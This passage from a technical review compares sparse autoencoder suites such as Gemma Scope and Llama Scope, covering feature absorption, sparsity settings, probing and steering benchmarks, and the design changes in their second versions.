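This example is weak evidence for that conclusion, because feature splitting would also produce a general feature for historical movements and a specific one for Brexit. The narrow SAE has 32,768 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so some linear combination of them will normally reproduce any direction, including the Brexit one. It is more useful to know whether a handful of them can. A better test would be to add the Brexit feature to the narrow SAE and measure the error on passages about Brexit. A large drop in error would mean the narrow SAE was missing information, while little change would mean the wide SAE has mostly repackaged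 what the narrow one already had.

Gemma Scope is better suited to this question because its SAEs come in six widths, each double the last, so a researcher can follow one concept as the width grows. Lieberum and colleagues consider it unclear whether learning combinations helps or harms later work with the features, and they don't claim that the wider SAEs are more useful. In EleutherAI's scores, the median for wide SAEs is slightly higher, by 0.03 to 0.04, but this may simply be because narrower concepts are easier to describe.

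*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B splits words that start with L into two features, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. This splitting is harmless because anyone looking for the concept can find both features and use them together. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

### Absorption

A more serious problem is that a general feature can stop firing on particular cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Chanin and colleagues, who call this absorption, found it by studying the first letter of a word, a property with known answers.

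In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of the 2B model, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on the word "short", but feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, does.

The researchers tested whether feature 1085 also supplied the missing information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that represents "starts with S". Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 would.

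They then gave the model prompts that asked for the first letter. Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. The "short" feature was therefore carrying the information that the word starts with S.

Sparsity makes this arrangement attractive. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short", with both at right angles and of length one. An SAE can represent the word in two ways:

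$$\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}=1\cdot\mathbf{p}+1\cdot\mathbf{c},\qquad \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}=\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both are exact, but the first uses two features and the second uses one, so Gemma Scope's L0 penalty is λ lower for the second every time the word appears. The general feature must then be inactive on "short". An encoder row of **p** − **c** is enough, because it gives a score of 1 on other words that start with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

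Llama Scope's training has no sparsity penalty λ, but it also favors combined features. Each token can have 50 active features. A combined feature takes up one of these instead of two, so the SAE can use another feature to reduce the remaining error.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy experiment with four known features in 50 dimensions. A small SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When a specific feature could fire only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the two independent features intact.

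"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in real SAEs by looking for words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's main features for that letter fired. A case counted only if one other feature contained some of the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This misses cases in which several features absorb the letter together, so the measured rates are probably too low. The method stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

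The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including Gemma Scope's 16,384- and 65,536-feature SAEs for the 2B model's residual stream. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. They also found it in SAEs they trained on two small models, including TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't test Llama Scope, but it probably has absorption too, since the cause is general and TopK doesn't prevent it.

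Neither team's interpretability test would reliably detect absorption. If a feature's 20 strongest contexts all contain words that start with S, the feature can get a perfect score, however many such words it misses. These misses matter most when someone wants to use a feature to detect something like deception, where a missed case is the main danger. Matryoshka training, a later method that trains nested SAEs of several widths together, is one attempt to fix absorption.

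### Is 50 active features the right number?

Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope's range of sparsity levels to study how L0 affects the first-letter features. At a low L0, these features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At a high L0, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words. F1, a score that combines both kinds of error, was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. No SAE did as well as the linear probe.

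By this measure, Llama Scope's *K* of 50 looks like a sensible compromise for a whole model, though it might be rather high for some early layers and too low for some later ones. The comparison is loose, since Gemma 2 2B is a much smaller model and spelling is only one kind of information. Chanin and colleagues also warn against inferring an optimal L0 from their results, because the best value varied by letter as well.

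An L0 that is too low can also make a feature mix concepts that often occur together. Suppose activations contain only two concepts, **a** and **b**, whose directions are at right angles and which each have strength 1. Only **a** is present on 40% of tokens, only **b** on another 40%, and both on the remaining 20%. An SAE with two features and no offsets can reconstruct every activation perfectly if it may use two features per token, with one feature pointing along **a** and the other along **b**.

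If *K* is 1, the same pure features lose one concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.20. The SAE can do better by tilting one feature. If the feature for **a** leans towards **b** by an angle *t*, and also handles the tokens with both concepts, the average error is

$$0.4\,\sin^2 t+0.2\,(1-\sin 2t).$$

This is smallest, about 0.12, at *t* = 22.5 degrees. At this angle, the feature contains some **b** even on tokens where only **a** is present. Training leads to this mixed feature because it gives a lower reconstruction error, so comparing reconstruction errors at a fixed *K* would lead to the wrong answer.

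Nobody knows how many concepts a typical Llama-3.1-8B activation contains, and the number surely differs between tokens and layers. Llama Scope's training allowed exactly 50 active features for every token at every layer. This fixed number favors mixing or absorbing concepts when an activation contains more than 50, and leaves room for features that add little when it contains fewer.

Changing the threshold of a trained Llama Scope SAE can't correct this, because the threshold affects only which features fire, not the decoder directions. Someone who suspects that a Llama Scope feature is a mixture would have to train another SAE with a different *K*, whereas Gemma Scope already has SAEs with other L0 values at the same location. Llama Scope's wide SAEs would also be worth checking for absorption, since they have 131,072 features, twice as many as any Gemma Scope SAE in the first-letter study.

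## Do the features help on practical tasks?

When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control, SAE features have mostly done worse than simpler methods. In tests from 2025, ordinary classifiers recognised concepts more reliably than Gemma Scope's features, and prompting steered the model much better. Only one of the main tests included Llama Scope, whose features also gave no advantage on average. SAEs look more useful for finding concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for, though simpler methods have reproduced some of those successes.

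### Classifying text

Researchers often use probes to detect things in a text, such as spam or false claims. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on the model's activations. The paper collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. It used Gemma Scope with Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope with Llama-3.1-8B.

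For each text, they took the activation at the last token and ran it through the SAE. They then ranked the features by how differently they fire on the two classes,

$$\big|\,\overline{f_i}^{\,\text{yes}}-\overline{f_i}^{\,\text{no}}\,\big|,$$

where each bar is an average over the training texts in that class. The SAE probe was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, on the top 16 or 128 features. Its competitors were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5.

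The researchers tested whether having SAE probes as an option would help someone choosing a method in practice. On each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. An extra option can lower the test AUC, because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked a Gemma Scope probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

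SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The team tried training sets of as few as two texts, classes as unequal as 5% to 95%, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAEs had a better chance of helping in these conditions because, if their features match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up irrelevant details from a small or messy training set.

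| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
| SAEs | three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million), each at its highest L0 | one, with 131,072 features and an L0 of 55 |
| Plenty of balanced data | slightly worse with SAE probes | no significant gain, but a few datasets with clear gains |
| Little data, unequal classes or wrong labels | no average gain | no average gain |
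| Texts unlike the training texts | often worse than logistic regression | not tested |
| Finding faults in datasets | useful, but simpler methods found the same faults | not tested |

Llama Scope probes clearly beat the other probes on a few datasets, and Gemma Scope probes had no similar gains. This doesn't show that Llama Scope is the better suite, because each result compares SAE probes with other probes on the same language model. A gain could also mean that the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B were harder for the other probes to use on that dataset.

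The test conditions also differed between the suites. Among Gemma Scope's SAEs, those with a higher L0 made better probes, and the team used one with an L0 of 193. Llama Scope has no SAE nearly as dense. On the other hand, having several Gemma Scope SAEs to choose from made it more likely that the selection procedure would pick one that did well by chance. It is safer to conclude that the lack of an advantage isn't specific to one suite, training method or language model.

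Gemma Scope's probes also performed poorly on unfamiliar text. The researchers changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but had an AUC of only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The description "mentions of living rooms" would have wrongly suggested that the feature worked in any language. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant improved performance on two of three datasets, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the texts.

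An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. The study used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe a better way of using the whole text, a learned weighted average over tokens, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

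In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked harder on the baseline. They also say that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had worked on Gemma Scope, so any bias towards their own method would have favoured SAEs.

### Steering a model

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler vectors. Its concepts came from Neuronpedia's feature descriptions, 500 for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs. Two of the SAEs were trained on layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two on layers of the 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts with and without it, including 144 for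 training.

The simplest competing method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Researchers can use the resulting direction to detect the concept and to steer the model. Another competing method, LoRA, is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights.

For steering, GPT-4o-mini scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

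| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

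The lowest steering score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the responses steered with SAE features failed completely on at least one of the three criteria. Stronger steering usually makes responses include the concept more often but follow the instruction less well.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular words instead of broader ideas. When the team used the training texts instead of the descriptions to pick a feature for each concept, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the detection problem came from matching features to descriptions. The higher score is still not usefully better than that of counting words, and picking features this way requires the same labelled texts that the simpler methods use.

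Better feature selection didn't improve the steering score, which fell slightly. A feature that fires on a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Similarly, the linear probe had one of the best scores for detection but one of the worst for steering.

AxBench did not include Llama Scope. AxBench notes that its setup can't handle TopK SAEs because it loads one feature at a time. Llama Scope's published SAEs use a threshold instead, so researchers could still run the same test on Llama-3.1-8B after generating texts for a new list of concepts.

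### Were the wrong features to blame?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* with a different way of choosing features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each Gemma Scope feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and found the tag that this share predicts best, with a heavy penalty for false positives. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features that passed a test of their effect on the model's output, then took the 50 best matches.

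They steered by setting the chosen feature to a fixed value α and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. If **f** is the original list of feature values and **f′** is the same list with feature *i* set to α, the new activation is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}')+\big(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\big)=\mathbf{x}+(\alpha-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Every other feature cancels out, so how well an SAE steers depends on whether this one direction is right, not on the SAE's overall accuracy.

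The selected features steered far better than those in the original AxBench test. On several forums, their scores were close to LoRA's AxBench score, though still below prompting's. The selected features also beat random features when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the gain doesn't come only from better labels. Omitting the test of a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference.

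This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what Gemma Scope's best features can do. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on these topics than on AxBench's, possibly because "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the automatic descriptions. LoRA might have done better on them too. The two studies also used different layers of the 9B model.

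The 2026 result is limited because the test used the topics that match the SAE's features best, whereas AxBench measures performance on a list of concepts drawn from the features. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature in the SAE matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and see it as more useful for checking what a feature means than for products. They didn't test Llama Scope.

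### Changing one concept without disturbing others

*SAEBench* includes eight measures, several of which test whether researchers can change one concept and leave others alone. In one, they copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Another starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers set some gender-related features, typically 20, to zero and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions.

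The benchmark's developers trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-160M. They used 500 million tokens to train these SAEs, an eighth of the amount used for Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs. They also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs on the 2B and 9B models, but Llama Scope isn't among the suites they list.

Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design, came first on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Reconstruction accuracy therefore poorly predicted which SAE would separate concepts best. On the two clearest measures, absorption and removing an unwanted association, the nested SAEs led by 30% to 40%.

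Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe. But in every design except Matryoshka, they tended to be worse at isolating a concept, probably because of feature splitting. Neither the original Llama Scope nor the original Gemma Scope uses Matryoshka training, so someone who wants to remove a concept with either suite should try the narrower SAEs as well as the wide ones.

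L0 values of 50 to 150 were a reasonable compromise, though the best value depended on the task. Llama Scope's *K* of 50 is at the lower end of that range. Values above 400 worked better on some of the tests of separating concepts.

The scores are mainly useful for comparing SAEs with one another. On several tasks, methods without an SAE outperform every SAE, but the developers kept those tasks to cover more aspects of SAE quality. When a concept must be detected with a single unit, SAE features clearly beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. Features are therefore better units for describing concepts than raw coordinates are, but an ordinary probe can use all the coordinates at once.

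### DeepMind's change of priorities

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed a test they considered important, which was to recognise that a user wants something harmful even when the request includes a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). They also said they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

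The team trained probes at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters. The team used Gemma Scope's SAEs and versions adapted from them, but not Llama Scope.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

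Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few sensible concepts. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the dataset's, in which case a faithful SAE would perform worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. That reader suggested using SAEs to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

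One of DeepMind's results is harder to explain this way. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction, without restricting them to a few features, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the real activation. The SAE must have discarded some information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to use. But the result doesn't show whether harmful intent is a single concept inside the model that the SAE missed or a combination of many small cues, and Smith and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

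In the discussion, a member of the DeepMind team said the decision was also based on negative results from other groups, known faults such as absorption, and how few successes the team had seen outside narrow or contrived tasks. The post calls the field "over-invested" in SAEs, but says they remain worth keeping as a tool and that work on their basic limitations is still valuable.

By December, the team had moved further from the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing tasks that relate to concrete safety goals and can be used to test methods on today's models. He cited, for example, work at Anthropic in which simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

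### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tests except the searches for faulty data, the researchers chose the concept in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, argues that this is why the results are negative. Researchers can collect examples of a known concept and train a classifier for it. But if they want to learn which unknown concepts bias a model or predict a health outcome, they have nothing to label yet, and an SAE can supply candidates.

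One Gemma Scope feature helped Kantamneni and colleagues find labeling errors in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset. The feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its activations often conflicted with the dataset's labels. Many of the disputed sentences were labeled grammatical but were plainly wrong, such as "He will can go". The combined vote of three language models differed from the labels on a quarter of 1,000 CoLA sentences.

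On the sentences that the vote marked as mislabelled, this single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the activations. This is one of the clearest successes for an SAE in the study. A plausible reason is that the probes had learned from the faulty labels, while the feature came from training without labels. But this is only one feature on one dataset, and the researchers singled it out after seeing it disagree with the labels.

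Another feature helped them find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. The feature fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. Smith and colleagues similarly used SAEs to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They removed these differences before the comparison, which took away a shortcut that the ordinary probes might have learned.

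But Kantamneni and colleagues later found both dataset problems with logistic regression as well, by looking at the sentences and tokens on which the classifier was most confident. This weakens the claim that such discoveries need SAEs. It doesn't show that the simpler method would have been as quick, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Logistic regression also gives only one direction for the whole task, while an SAE gives a list of separate features, many of which already have descriptions on Neuronpedia.

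Marks similarly conceded that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. He thinks SAEs are more promising when people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but can't collect data that isolates it. Removing gender from a profession classifier was meant to be an example, because SAE features made it possible without texts labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the SAE result less impressive.

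### Would better SAEs close the gap?

In DeepMind's experiment, the features were partly useful for detecting harmful intent. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the instruction-tuned model had not been trained on the model's actual responses, so the team trained some of them further on conversations. This closed about half the gap to ordinary probes. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations worked about as well, so the features left over from the original training probably did not limit the adapted SAEs. Smith and colleagues recommend starting from an SAE trained on ordinary text and adding a little chat data, which takes less compute than training a new one. The same approach might help Llama Scope users who study chat models, but none of these studies tested it.

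Newer designs have helped less with classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 features on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The eight included Matryoshka SAEs, which did very well at separating concepts in SAEBench. Probes built on the later SAEs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between datasets.

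The two results are compatible. A probe can combine 16 features, so it doesn't need any one of them to contain the whole concept, but someone who wants to switch off a single concept needs one feature that contains all of it. Smith and colleagues cited Matryoshka training as a recent reason for optimism, and DeepMind used it later that year in Gemma Scope 2.

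## How did each team change its design in its second suite?

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, expanded the suite to every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, with a chat version of every SAE. OpenMOSS's Llama Scope 2, which Neuronpedia lists under April 2026, is for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B rather than a Llama model. It combines transcoders for the MLPs with a new sparse component that replaces the attention layers.

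Both teams built on earlier work that Anthropic advanced in 2025 with *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic's researchers trained sparse, more interpretable components to imitate the MLPs of an 18-layer language model, replaced the MLPs with them, and traced how the resulting "replacement model" processed individual prompts. This method needs such components at every layer, and the first Gemma Scope had a full set only for its smallest model.

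### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

The suite covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The SAEs are trained at the same three sites as in the first suite. Google DeepMind trained a basic set at every layer and a fuller set at four layers, which are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

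| | Every layer | Four layers per model |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | 16,000 and 262,000 features; target L0 of 10 or 100 | 16,000 to 262,000 features, or a million in the residual stream; target L0 of 10, 50 or 150 |
| Transcoders | 16,000 and 262,000; 10 or 100 | 16,000 to 262,000; 10, 50 or 150 |
| Crosscoders, each spanning all four layers | none | 65,000 to a million; 50 or 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 262,000 and 524,000; 50 or 150; only for the 270M and 1B models | none |

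The five models have 188 layers in total, so three sites and two widths give 1,128 SAEs for the base models before counting sparsity levels, compared with 408 in the first suite's main grid. The second suite covers all 62 layers of its largest model, whereas the first had SAEs at only three points in the largest Gemma 2 model.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features related to a behaviour. These SAEs exist only at the four selected layers. At any other layer, a researcher must choose between a very sparse SAE and one with about 100 active features.

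### Setting the sparsity in advance

In the first Gemma Scope, developers learned an SAE's L0 only by training it. Gemma Scope 2 uses a quadratic penalty around a target:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0-L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2 .$$

The slope of this expression, 4λ(*L*₀ − *L*₀ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ)/*L*₀ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ, is the rate at which the penalty rises as more features activate. With a target of 50, the slope is zero at an L0 of 50, λ at 62.5 and 4λ at 100. Below 50 it is negative, so activating more features lowers the penalty. DeepMind chose the factor 2/*L*₀ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ to make the slope roughly match the old penalty's λ at twice the target, but the printed formula gives 4λ there.

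The factor is still useful because it makes the penalty equally strong for every target. In the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried in 2024, when the number of active features was twice the target, one more active feature added 0.2λ to the penalty with a target of 10 but only 0.02λ with a target of 100. Developers would have needed a different λ for each target.

DeepMind gives the formula for a single activation. If the training code also penalises each token separately, it discourages tokens from having different numbers of active features, which makes the SAE behave more like TopK. With a target of 50, for example, two tokens with 20 and 80 active features would both be penalised even though their average is 50. Penalising the average over a batch would avoid this problem.

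### Features that fire too often

JumpReLU training had left a few features that fired on more than a tenth of all tokens. A feature that is active in so many unrelated passages is hard to describe, so DeepMind added a second penalty on high-frequency features. The straight-through estimator already used for the L0 penalty can also provide gradients for this one, because a feature's frequency is its contribution to L0, averaged over the batch.

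With an aggressive version of the penalty, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. DeepMind checked this on residual-stream SAEs using 50,000 sequences, or about 51 million tokens. The evaluation doesn't compare SAEs trained with and without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on reconstruction accuracy is unclear.

The benefit for interpretability is probably modest. DeepMind scored features in residual-stream SAEs for the base 1B model with a test much like EleutherAI's detection test, except that the language model writing each explanation also read passages where the feature doesn't fire. Features that fire more often scored only slightly worse. Higher L0 and greater width improved reconstruction but had little effect on these scores.

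### Matryoshka training and absorption

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, is meant to reduce absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. If **x̂**₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features, the reconstruction loss in its basic form is a sum over several values of *m*:

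$$\sum_{m}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert^2 .$$

In the earlier example, the activation for the word "short" is **p** + **c**, where **p** stands for "starts with S", **c** stands for the rest of the meaning, and both have length one. Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature, and training adds the first group's error to the error of the whole SAE.

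- If both features fire, the first group reconstructs **p** and misses **c**, for an error of 1. The whole SAE has no error. With two active features, the total loss is 1 + 2λ.
- If the "short" feature absorbs the general one, the first group reconstructs nothing, for an error of 2. The whole SAE again has no error. With one active feature, the total is 2 + λ.

Absorption now pays only when λ is greater than 1. Without the nested loss, it paid at any λ above zero.

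DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with "a version of Matryoshka loss" and supports the method with earlier results, such as those in *SAEBench*. The technical paper's evaluation has no absorption test, and DeepMind hopes other researchers will study whether Matryoshka training helps with feature splitting. Anyone relying on a Gemma Scope 2 feature to catch every case of something therefore still has reason to check for missed cases.

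### SAEs trained on real conversations

DeepMind trained the first suite's chat SAEs without any real responses. For Gemma Scope 2, it took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma 3 model generate its own responses. It then trained each base-model SAE further on these conversations, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. Starting from the base-model SAEs also makes it easier to compare features before and after instruction tuning, since many of them should remain recognisable.

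DeepMind also gave a select few SAEs a short extra round of end-to-end training, which targets the reconstruction errors that most disturb the model's predictions. The extra round minimises

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The training code treats α as a constant when it computes slopes. With β = 1, reducing the KL term by 1% is therefore worth as much as reducing the reconstruction error by 1%, whatever the size of either. This lets developers use the same β at different layers.

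### Transcoders with a shortcut

Transcoders suit circuit tracing because the connection between two of them is simple. If feature *i* in one layer has strength *f*ᵢ and direction **d**ᵢ, and feature *j* in a later layer has encoder row **w**ⱼ, then the direct effect of *i* on *j*'s pre-activation, leaving out normalisation, is

$$f_i\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Only *f*ᵢ depends on the prompt, because the part in brackets comes from the transcoders' weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this separation between the two parts to trace circuits through MLPs.

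The first Gemma Scope's transcoders disturbed the model more than its MLP SAEs did. One possible reason is that part of what an MLP does is close to linear. Suppose an MLP outputs half of its input plus something extra when the text is about physics. Passing on half of an arbitrary vector takes a great many features, while the extra part may take only one. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes skip transcoders, which have an additional matrix from input to output:

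$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The matrix **W**ₛₖᵢₚ handles the linear part of the computation, and the features handle the rest. DeepMind trained transcoders with and without the matrix and found that including it lowered FVU at the same L0. The announcement calls the skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis, usually with 16,000 features because the computation needed grows quickly with graph size. However, whatever passes through **W**ₛₖᵢₚ has no feature of its own, so someone reading the circuit can't look up a description of that step.

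### Features that span several layers

Single-layer SAEs duplicate features from neighbouring layers and may miss part of any feature spread over several layers. Gemma Scope 2 has two kinds of model that address both problems.

A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers at once, so one feature can have a different direction at each layer. DeepMind's crosscoders are "weakly causal", meaning that each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

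A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does the same for MLPs. Each feature reads the input of one MLP and can contribute to the output of that MLP and every later one. With **f**ₖ for the features that read at layer *k*, the prediction for layer ℓ is, apart from an offset,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell}\mathbf{W}_{k\to \ell}\,\mathbf{f}_k .$$

If a model passes a concept through ten MLPs in a row, separate transcoders need ten features for it, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may need only one, which makes the resulting circuits shorter. But a CLT needs a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. The 26-layer 1B model needs 351 of these matrices, and the 62-layer 27B model would need 1,953. This is probably why only the two smallest models have CLTs.

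To save compute, DeepMind started its multi-layer models from the features of trained single-layer models. Joining all these features produced many copies of the same concept. To avoid this, the team went through the layers in order, and each time it chose a feature, it marked the most similar feature in each later layer as already covered. It then lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps. The features changed only moderately during training, which suggests that the single-layer versions were already good approximations.

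DeepMind compared the two kinds of transcoder using attribution graphs, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes as networks whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the predicted token. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and "error nodes" represent what the features did not reconstruct. CLTs generally needed fewer nodes than separate transcoders to explain the same share of the influence on a prediction, and skip connections helped both. The published plot covers a single prompt on the instruction-tuned 1B model, so it illustrates the advantage but does not reliably estimate its size.

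A compact graph can still leave much unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers replaced all MLPs with a CLT and made no corrections, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Attribution graphs avoid this mismatch by copying the original model's attention patterns and adding back the errors for the prompt in question. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder imitates an MLP, from replacement, which is how well the whole model predicts text after the substitution. DeepMind reports FVU, a measure of reconstruction, for its CLTs but gives no replacement figure, so its results don't show whether these CLTs could explain the 1B model's behaviour without corrections.

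### Why Llama Scope's attention features died

OpenMOSS had suspected that many features in Llama Scope's wide attention SAEs were inactive because attention outputs don't contain that many features. Members of the team later found a better explanation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention outputs vary mostly within a limited part of the activation space and that SAE training handles this badly.

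Their main measure is effective rank. They collected 10 million activations from a site, found the perpendicular directions along which these vary, and measured how much they vary along each. They combined these amounts into one number with the formula that Lieberum and colleagues used for the effective number of active features. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank would be 4,096. It was about 60% of that, or roughly 2,500, for attention outputs and about 90%, or 3,700, for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

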